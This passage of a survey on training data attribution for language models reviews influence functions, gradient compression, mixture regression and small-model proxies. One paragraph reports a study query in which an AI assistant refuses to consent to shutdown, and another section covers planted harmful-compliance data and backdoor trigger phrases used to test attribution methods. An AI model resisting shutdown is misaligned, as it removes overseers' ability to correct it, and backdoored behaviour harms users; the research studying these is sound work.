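| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

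Using the correct optimizer improved the forecasts in every setting, and so did smaller steps. Forecasts were nearly perfect for examples removed close to the end of training and got worse for earlier ones, because each step after the removal adds error. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the first-order approximation, but some of it may come from their method's approximation of the Hessian or, for the larger models, from tracking only a random sample of the parameters.

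Their remedies are to match the optimizer, prefer small steps and short stretches of training, and check an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. On digit classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. For choosing data during training, they recommend looking only a few steps ahead. For a small classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a step size of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

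The study didn't analyse MAGIC, which has no optimizer mismatch but still extrapolates from a first derivative. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, compares MAGIC with AdamW-influence on GPT-2 after one pass over 512 short sequences. The correlation between predictions and the results of actual removals was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for MAGIC, and AdamW-influence was faster. A good approximation can evidently match the exact derivative for short runs. The library also ran attribution on OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

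### Long runs and new seeds

MAGIC's classifier trained for only 600 steps, and its language models started from pretrained parameters. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on pretraining from scratch in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained GPT-2-style models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic and measured the loss on a type of two-step problem missing from the training data.

The full computation failed on a model with 86 million parameters because the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which exceeds the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping the metagradient's size during the backward pass made every score finite but not accurate, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained subsets,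 so they can't rule out a moderate correlation, but both are far below 0.96. A larger stabilising constant in the optimizer prevented the model from learning the arithmetic at all.

Differentiating through short stretches of training worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues differentiated through a 100-step window from each of four checkpoints, then deleted random 1% subsets of the data used in that window and retrained from the checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. On the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps lowered the score to −0.08, although the batch size changed too. A window's forecast covers only the data seen in those steps, so it can't predict what the model would do if it had never seen that material.

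The rankings were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, scores for the same blocks of text had rank correlations of −0.01 to 0.09 across runs. Averaging over seeds should still recover the average effect, but slowly. If scores from different runs correlate at 0.09, the average of ten runs would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the true average.

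Patterns across categories of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples, which spell out each step of a calculation in the format of the test, were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

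## Applying the estimators to large language models

MAGIC's forecasts for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B were almost exact, but the method must replay training separately for each measured quantity, and it has not worked on a full pretraining run from scratch. Researchers tracing a large language model's behaviour to its pretraining data therefore use estimators that start from the finished model and need less computation. Even these need shortcuts at this scale, so they use a rough approximation of the curvature, compress the gradients, score only part of the corpus and work from a single checkpoint. Researchers almost never retrain the full model to check the forecast.

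### Storage and compute

Influence scores require a gradient for every candidate training example. Chang and colleagues studied a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million passages. At 4 bytes per number, storing a gradient over every parameter for each passage would take about 12 million terabytes. Their method, TrackStar, shrinks each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which would reduce the total to about 96 terabytes.

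| | Numbers per passage | Storage per passage | Storage for the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 8 billion | 32 gigabytes | 11.7 million terabytes |
| Compressed gradient | 65,536 | 262 kilobytes | 96 terabytes |

Chang and colleagues report an index of 87 terabytes, which matches the last figure if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes. The compression is about 122,000-fold, but the index is still roughly 150 times the size of the text, assuming four characters per token.

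TrackStar compresses gradients by random projection, as TRAK does, but an ordinary projection matrix would be enormous. A weight matrix in the model's feed-forward layers has 4,096 by 16,384 entries, and projecting its gradient to 4,096 numbers in one step would take a random matrix with 275 billion entries. TrackStar instead multiplies the gradient by a thin random matrix on each side, which leaves a block of 64 by 64 numbers. The two thin matrices have only 1.3 million entries between them. Compression also shrinks the curvature matrix from 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for the full model to 4.3 billion, or 268 million once TrackStar drops the entries linking its 16 blocks.

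Compressing gradients adds noise, which matters more as the corpus grows. After an ordinary random projection to 65,536 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients typically differs from zero by about 0.004. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the highest similarity would be about 0.02 by chance alone, enough to outrank a passage with a weak but real connection. Chang and colleagues' results had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at the largest number of dimensions that fit in memory.

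Building the index of gradients takes one forward and one backward pass over the whole corpus. Pretraining went through the corpus twice, so building the index takes roughly half as much arithmetic. The index can then be reused for every new query.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of the queries (the outputs whose sources they wanted to find) instead of storing training gradients. They scored dozens of queries during a single pass over the training text. This is called query batching, but each new batch of queries needs another pass.

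The shortcut used to reduce computation can change the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC in three ways to a small set of test sentences and 500,000 candidate sentences, then compared how each version ranked the relevant candidates. Correcting for curvature before compressing gave nearly the same order as doing both in one step, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Query batching agreed much less with the other versions, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75, but it put almost as many relevant sentences in the top ten. A method can therefore be good at finding relevant text even though its detailed ranking depends on the shortcut.

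### Influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million. Their scores covered only the feed-forward layers and left out the attention layers, which move information between words. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, selected partly with TF-IDF, a keyword weighting, to find text that shared distinctive words with the query. They also computed the scores on the pretrained model, although the answers they studied came from a fine-tuned version of it.

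One query was a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring sequences all shared short strings with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One of these sequences was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer is sorry that the crew can't stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared few words with the answer but had a related theme.

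A few training sequences scored far above the rest, but the total influence was spread over many sequences. If the scores are right, deleting the top few sequences would seldom remove a behaviour. Scores also fell almost to zero when a training sequence contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this reflects how the models learned or a weakness of the estimator.

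Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, the slightly adjusted model that the damped influence formula approximates. EK-FAC matched it about as well as the older LiSSA solver and was far faster. They didn't test whether the adjusted model resembles a retrained one, and they expected the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, such as when new circuits form (groups of parameters that carry out a task together). The shutdown result is therefore good evidence about which text pulls the finished model towards such an answer, but weak evidence that a model pretrained without the science fiction would have answered differently.

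### TrackStar and keyword search

TrackStar's score is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a query and a training passage, after two corrections. The first divides each gradient entry by its typical size across examples, using statistics the optimizer already stores. The second applies a curvature matrix estimated partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.

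The earlier comparison with the keyword ranking BM25 used Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues repeated it with the same 5,415 facts on all 365 million passages of the pretraining corpus. A second model judged whether a passage supported a fact, and its judgments had error rates of 11% to 13% in a manual check. Gecko, in the table, is a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

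| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without curvature or normalisation | 1.5% | +0.04% |

As with the Wikipedia sentences, keyword search found more passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on normalisation, which scales every gradient to length 1. Without it, long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest. But the influence formula includes the size of the gradient, which normalisation removes, so TrackStar's scores can rank passages but can't be added up to predict how much a loss would change.

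TRAK did badly on this task when it had to search all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. It ranked a supporting sentence in the top ten for 0.1% of the facts, and the sentences it chose slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. With only 300 distracting sentences per fact, it performed about as well as Park and colleagues had reported. Chang and colleagues traced most of the poor performance to the missing normalisation and to a correction that TRAK applies to whole passages instead of single tokens.

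The passages that TrackStar ranked highest often contained part of a fact. For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in it. For example, Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for that fact was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who campaigned on Ethiopian human rights. A model could well have guessed the city from the association between the name and Ethiopia. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. Passages that stated the fact made up a larger share of TrackStar's results as models grew and trained for longer.

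TrackStar's advantage over BM25 did not appear in a different test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on out-of-copyright books. For each method, they trained the model for one more step on the ten passages the method ranked highest for a sentence the model had generated, then measured how much the sentence's probability changed in either direction. On Wikipedia, the average change was 57% for BM25's passages, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random ones.

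Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Chang and colleagues averaged the signed change in the probability of a short correct answer, so decreases offset increases, while Berdoz and colleagues counted changes in either direction for a whole sentence. Berdoz and colleagues also left out TrackStar's query-based curvature and used far smaller models. Still, TrackStar did no better than chance in their test, so a method tested on facts may not work on free text.

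Berdoz and colleagues work in reverse, training one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it. They then rank the training passages by how much their losses differ between the two copies. On Wikipedia, the ten passages this method ranked highest changed the probability by 78%. In a retraining check on the books, which covered only four generated sentences, they removed between 20 and 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data. The loss on those sentences rose more when they removed the passages their own method chose than when they removed those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

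### Tests on fine-tuned chat models

A one-step test measures influence at the end of training. Another test is to plant data whose effect is already known and check whether the scores find it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* with two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. To save compute, they fine-tuned only small add-on matrices. They tested three gradient-based scores: a plain dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, which is a fast approximation designed for this kind of fine-tuning. They compared these with a simple alternative, the similarity between the model's internal states at the last token of two texts.

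The training data for the first task combined 20 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers with harmless instructions. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of new harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.5% after fine-tuning on a mixture, so the 20 examples were clearly responsible. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was one of these 20.

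| Harmful share of the data (also the chance level) | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Internal-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

With 8% harmful data, none of the three gradient-based scores beat a random pick on Llama 2. All of them did on Mistral, but the best reached only 21%. Internal-state similarity found a harmful example almost every time, but it was much worse at finding all of them. At the 8% level, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral, so deleting those 20 to remove the cause of the behaviour would have missed many harmful examples.

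The second task was to match a test example to training examples of the same class. On arithmetic problems, every method ranked an example of the right class first at least 94% of the time. On ten kinds of sentence transformation, the gradient-based scores did so 14% to 54% of the time, while internal-state similarity did so every time. The third task used backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. The gradient-based scores found a matching example 72% to 82% of the time when the data contained one trigger, but 16% to 43% of the time when it contained five different triggers.

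These two tasks are less convincing than the first as tests of influence, because Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class or with the same trigger matter most, which favours a similarity measure. They partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by internal-state similarity produced better models on the sentence transformations and on an emotion-recognition task.

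Li and colleagues blame the failures partly on the curvature estimate. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has appreciable curvature in very few directions, so after damping, its inverse does little more than multiply every gradient by the same constant. LiSSA and the plain dot product gave nearly identical results in most tests, which fits this argument. But Li and colleagues consider only the number of curved directions, not whether the gradients lie in them. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the training examples' gradients lie entirely within the curved directions, where the correction is largest, so a better approximation might still have helped.

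Convergence is another suggested problem. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient-based scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, while internal-state similarity stayed accurate. Someone with only one checkpoint may have no way to tell whether it gives accurate gradient-based scores.

Their most general objection is that influence functions track changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This comparison doesn't count against the influence formula, which multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the measured quantity, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. A bigger problem may be that these scores estimate the effect on the loss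 on one particular answer, which is not the same as the model's tendency to comply.

### Removing the data first

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on pretraining data whose effect they had first confirmed by retraining. Their test has three steps:

1. Find every training sentence that contains a given grammatical construction or supports a given fact, and set those sentences aside.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
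3. Compute influence scores for those items in the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences come from the set that the second model never saw.

Each grammar test item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Each training sentence's ranking score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that whatever the two test sentences had in common would cancel.

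The models were GPT-2-type networks trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To reduce computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences and compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 by 64 numbers. The next table gives the results for the largest model. Its last three columns show the share of the top ten that came from the removed set.

| Construction | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
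|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the sentences destroyed the ability for three of the four constructions. The models kept most of their ability with "there are", probably because the filter missed some of those sentences. It caught 78% of them in a hand-checked sample. The filter for "which" questions caught only 62%, so some of the supposed errors in that row may be correct sentences that it failed to label.

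K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts, where scores were lower. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences that mention both names in the fact, a narrower set than the one they had removed. These sentences made up at most 35% of the top ten for the model trained on mixed public-domain text and at most 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. Deleting the supporting sentences had so little effect on accuracy that few facts qualified for this test. Only 52 facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia went from right to wrong.

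Keyword search again did well on one kind of item. BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where K-FAC scored 30%. Subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves only the pronoun to search for, and Sindlinger and colleagues had chosen the removed sentences by searching for the same pronouns, so BM25 was almost certain to succeed. It roughly equalled K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on everything else.

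Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly from outside the removed set were still related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun but links a possessive to a male subject in a similar way. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation, since a single name makes up most of a very short text. Normalisation keeps long passages from dominating TrackStar's rankings, but it seems to let very short ones rank highly.

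Scores did not improve steadily with more training data. For "himself" and "herself", the share from the removed set was much higher for models trained on less data, but it changed only modestly for the other constructions. Larger models in the study were also trained on more data, so the effects of model size and amount of data can't be separated.

Two further results weaken the case for using these scores to forecast. Subtracting the incorrect sentence was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but someone investigating a real output usually has no matched incorrect version. The scores also recovered the relevant sentences for test items that the full model had never learned. For reflexives and "which" questions, the rate was nearly the same as for items where removal had changed the answer. In those cases a high score partly reflected shared wording. Even where the test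 succeeded, it showed only that the right sentences ranked near the top. It did not compare the predicted size of their effect with the actual size.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if several methods gave the same ranking. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, then applied every method to 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

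Across models and datasets, methods from the same family usually rated the same documents as similar, but methods from different families mostly did not. Rankings by gradients and by text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Even within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity had negligible correlation with an influence function that used an approximate Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only the pairing of embeddings with word overlap exceeded 65%. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with uncorrelated rankings may still agree on the relative importance of individual documents, which would explain why they often do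 equally well in practice.

That reading is too favorable to the gradient methods. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each test example, and a rule with a single input can only keep or reverse the first method's order. Without reversals, two methods agree on the order of a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so a correlation near zero means they agree on only about half. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore implies that the methods gave similar orders for some test examples and opposite orders for others. A reversed order is a serious error in a forecast because it confuses data that support an answer with data that work against it.

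Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their comparison doesn't establish which method is right. It is still relevant to a common way of saving compute, selecting candidates with a fast method and scoring only those with a slower one. They recommend choosing both methods from the same family. Grosse and colleagues selected passages by word overlap, using TF-IDF, and scored them with EK-FAC, which uses gradients. Their filter may therefore have discarded some of the passages that EK-FAC would have ranked highest.

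## Using small models and coarse data groups as stand-ins

To avoid the expense of repeatedly pretraining a large model, researchers can train a small stand-in, often called a proxy, and assume that a change to the data would affect the large model in the same way. They can also forecast the effects of whole sources or topics instead of single documents, which cuts the number of effects to estimate from hundreds of millions to a few dozen or a few hundred. Many projects combine the two methods.

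### Regression on mixture proportions

Developers usually assemble a pretraining set from sources such as web pages, code and books, and choose what share of the text comes from each. If every document in a source has the same weight, f(**w**) depends only on those shares. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits a function that predicts a loss from the shares. This function is a datamodel with one input for each of 17 sources, rather than one for each training example.

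One method is to train many small models on random data mixtures, fit a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, and apply it to a very large number of untried mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds. The last steps are to average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and train the large model on the result.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with three sources: Hacker News (forum posts), GitHub (code) and PhilPapers (philosophy). The measured quantity is the loss on StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Suppose three small models gave these invented results:

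| Mixture | Hacker News | GitHub | PhilPapers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 4.0 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.7 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4.3 |

Between A and B, 30% of the text moves from Hacker News to GitHub and the loss falls by 0.3, so GitHub's coefficient must be 1 lower than Hacker News's. By the same reasoning from A to C, PhilPapers' coefficient is 1 higher. The linear fit is

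loss = 4 × Hacker News + 3 × GitHub + 5 × PhilPapers.

For an untried mixture of 60%, 30% and 10%, it predicts 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.8. The forecast for dropping PhilPapers from mixture A depends on what replaces it, because the shares must add up to 100%. The predicted loss falls to 3.9 if Hacker News takes the 10% and to 3.8 if GitHub does.

A linear fit can't be used to find a balance between sources, because its lowest predicted loss is always at an extreme. Here that extreme is training only on code, although such a model would probably struggle with questions written in English. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can capture diminishing returns. Work on data-mixing laws instead fits an explicit formula relating the sources' shares to the loss.

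They fitted both regressions to 512 models with 1 million parameters each. All 512 together took about 2% of the compute of a single run with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on new mixtures:

| Models trained on new mixtures | Linear | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 60 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.89 | 0.99 |
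| 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The mixture the method chose had a lower loss than any of the 64 others tried at 1 billion parameters. For the same compute, many short runs worked better than a few long ones. The method predicts the ranking of mixtures very well, but it doesn't give the size of an effect in the large model, whose losses are on a different scale. Random mixtures also differ greatly, so they are easier to rank than the similar alternatives a developer often has to choose between.

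### Agreement across model sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from existing collections, such as Wikipedia and books, and algorithms selected the other four, including one chosen to make performance worse. The largest models had 760 million parameters. Stand-ins with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute, yet the datasets that gave them higher losses generally gave the large models higher losses too. For stand-ins that used 370 times less compute, this relationship was weaker on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

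A small model could be informative about a task even when it was bad at it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. Small and large models agreed less dependably on individual test examples. Agreement was high for most HellaSwag examples but weaker for SQuAD, so a forecast of average loss carries over to the large model more safely than a forecast for one answer.

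Attribution scores also transferred from small models to large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict the largest classifier's outputs. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the largest model and 0.19 with scores from a model 1,000 times smaller. The small model's scores gave nearly as good forecasts as the largest model's, but both sets of forecasts were weak.

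Choosing between Wikipedia and code is much easier than choosing between two cleaned versions of the same web crawl. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 data recipes that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. With a 125-million-parameter model, a slight change in the learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed the ranking of a web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

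They explain this with the change in validation loss after one step of size η:

change ≈ −η(v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, and v and H are the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss. Suppose v · g is 1.0 for recipe A and 0.9 for recipe B, while gᵀHg is 20 for A and 5 for B. With η = 0.001, A lowers the loss more. With η = 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.039, so the order flips.

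Their remedy is to train the stand-in with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. They ranked the 23 recipes using the stand-in, then compared that ranking with one from 1-billion-parameter models whose training settings were tuned separately for each recipe. The two rankings disagreed badly when the stand-in was trained at a standard learning rate, but their rank correlation rose above 0.95 when the rate was at least 30 times lower. Much of the apparent failure of small-model rankings to carry over was therefore due to how the small models were trained, not to their size.

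### Stand-ins built to preserve influence

A ready-made small model may learn from data in a different way from the large one. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, instead compress the target model itself. Their method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix W with a simpler matrix Ŵ, the product of two thin ones, chosen to minimise

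‖S^½ (W − Ŵ) A^½‖²,

where A and S are K-FAC's two factors, built from a layer's inputs and its output gradients. They make an error count for more where inputs are large or the loss is sensitive, which are the places where it would distort influence scores most. A short second stage trains the compressed model to match the target's gradients and outputs.

Chen and colleagues used each stand-in to pick the best 5% of an instruction dataset, then fine-tuned the target model on that selection. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, with the size of the scoring model in brackets:

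| Target model | Scores from the target | Ready-made small model | IProX, light compression | IProX, heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma 3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 (3B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

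For Llama, scoring the data took 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including compression, compared with about 90 minutes with the full model and 40 with the ready-made model.

In three of the four rows, the lightly compressed model selected better data than the target did. A stand-in that perfectly reproduced the target's influence scores would have selected the same data and tied with it. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that the selections are useful, but poor evidence that the stand-in reproduces the target's influences. Chen and colleagues measured how well compression preserves influences on a four-layer toy network. Ordinary compression damaged the ranking of influences much sooner than the loss, and their weighted version preserved the ranking better. Their main comparisons leave out a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen data, so it's hard to tell how much any of the scores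 helped.

### Pooling document scores into topics and formats

Averaging documents' scores within coarse groups can also reduce noise. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, studied OLMo3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has released its pretraining data. They sorted web documents into 576 groups (24 topics by 24 formats) and sampled up to 10,000 from each, about 5.7 million in all. They scored every document with TrackStar against four multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the scores within each group.

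If errors in the document scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would cut the error by a factor of 100. Averaging does not reduce an error that the documents in a group share.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the study's project page, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues report that SocialIQA, which tests everyday reasoning about people, stood out from the other three benchmarks. Those were ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) and two parts of MMLU (knowledge of social science, and of science and technology). Across the 576 groups, SocialIQA's scores had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other benchmarks, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The strongest positive scores for SocialIQA came from customer support, literature and social life, while those for the other three came from documentation.

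One odd group has a large effect on that result. Text that the classifiers labelled as literature in a customer-support format scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA, so it accounts for about 44% of the variance across all 576 groups. It scored well below average for both parts of MMLU. Based on the published figures, leaving this group out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to roughly 0.35, so SocialIQA would still be the outlier but less extreme. Documents in the group average 245 words, far below the sample's average of about 1,850 tokens, so a shared bias towards short texts may explain part of its score.

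### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues couldn't retrain a 7-billion-parameter model without each group, so they used unlearning. For each topic, they trained the finished model to forget the documents with the highest influence on a benchmark. They then compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after forgetting random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three seeds, each benchmark had 72 such comparisons:

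| Benchmark | Median extra fall in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Forgetting the documents chosen by score did clearly more harm than forgetting random ones on only one of the four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more harm. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* mentions only the SocialIQA result. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the comparison tests the ranking of documents within a topic, not whether literature as a whole matters more to social reasoning than, say, software does.

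Unlearning is also a weaker check than retraining because it doesn't show what the model would have learned without the documents. Each run targeted at most 2,000 documents out of 1.26 billion, and a model pretrained without them would almost certainly have learned the same things from similar text. Unlearning instead pushes a trained model away from the documents, which can damage related abilities. It can also remove too little. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that suppressed knowledge can come back when a model trains on unrelated facts, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. They recommend unlearning only for screening candidates, followed by retraining or by continued pretraining from saved checkpoints.

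### Effects that reverse with more compute

An effect measured accurately on a small model can have the opposite sign on a large one. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found this for one of the most common pretraining data decisions, removing low-quality web text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text.

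For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters beat the unfiltered sample, and this showed no sign of changing with more training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters once training was long enough. Large models gained even from documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled. Their explanation is that a small model has to use some of its capacity to fit the junk, while a large one can fit it separately and still learn any useful information it contains. Filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often.

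The reversal needs more compute as the pool of text grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered data overtook training on data from RefinedWeb, a standard filter, after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a reversal on the 240 trillion tokens in their full copy of Common Crawl would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. That is a long way to extrapolate from 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to help when compute is scarce. They also expect false statements that look like good text to harm models of any size, though a brief search found few of them in Common Crawl.

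So f depends on the model's size and the length of training as well as on **w**. If a 15-million-parameter model is used to forecast that filtering lowers the loss, the forecast would be correct for that model but wrong for a billion-parameter model trained for long enough. Scoring the small model's forecasts against retrained small models wouldn't reveal the error.

Repetition causes a similar mismatch in mixture regressions. Suppose a source holds 5 billion tokens and gets a 20% share of the mixture. A stand-in trained on 1 billion tokens uses 200 million from that source, with no repeats. A large model trained on 100 billion tokens goes through the whole source four times. The regression therefore measures the value of new text from the source, while the large model would train mostly on repeated text.

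Testing models of several sizes offers some protection. If filtering lowers the loss by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 in three successively larger models, the shrinking benefit suggests that filtering could raise the loss in a still larger one, which the smallest model's result alone would not show. It also helps if stand-ins repeat the data about as often as the planned run will. Neither precaution is certain to reveal such a reversal, but a recommendation based on one small model and one length of training has no protection against it.

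### Attribution against cheaper selection rules

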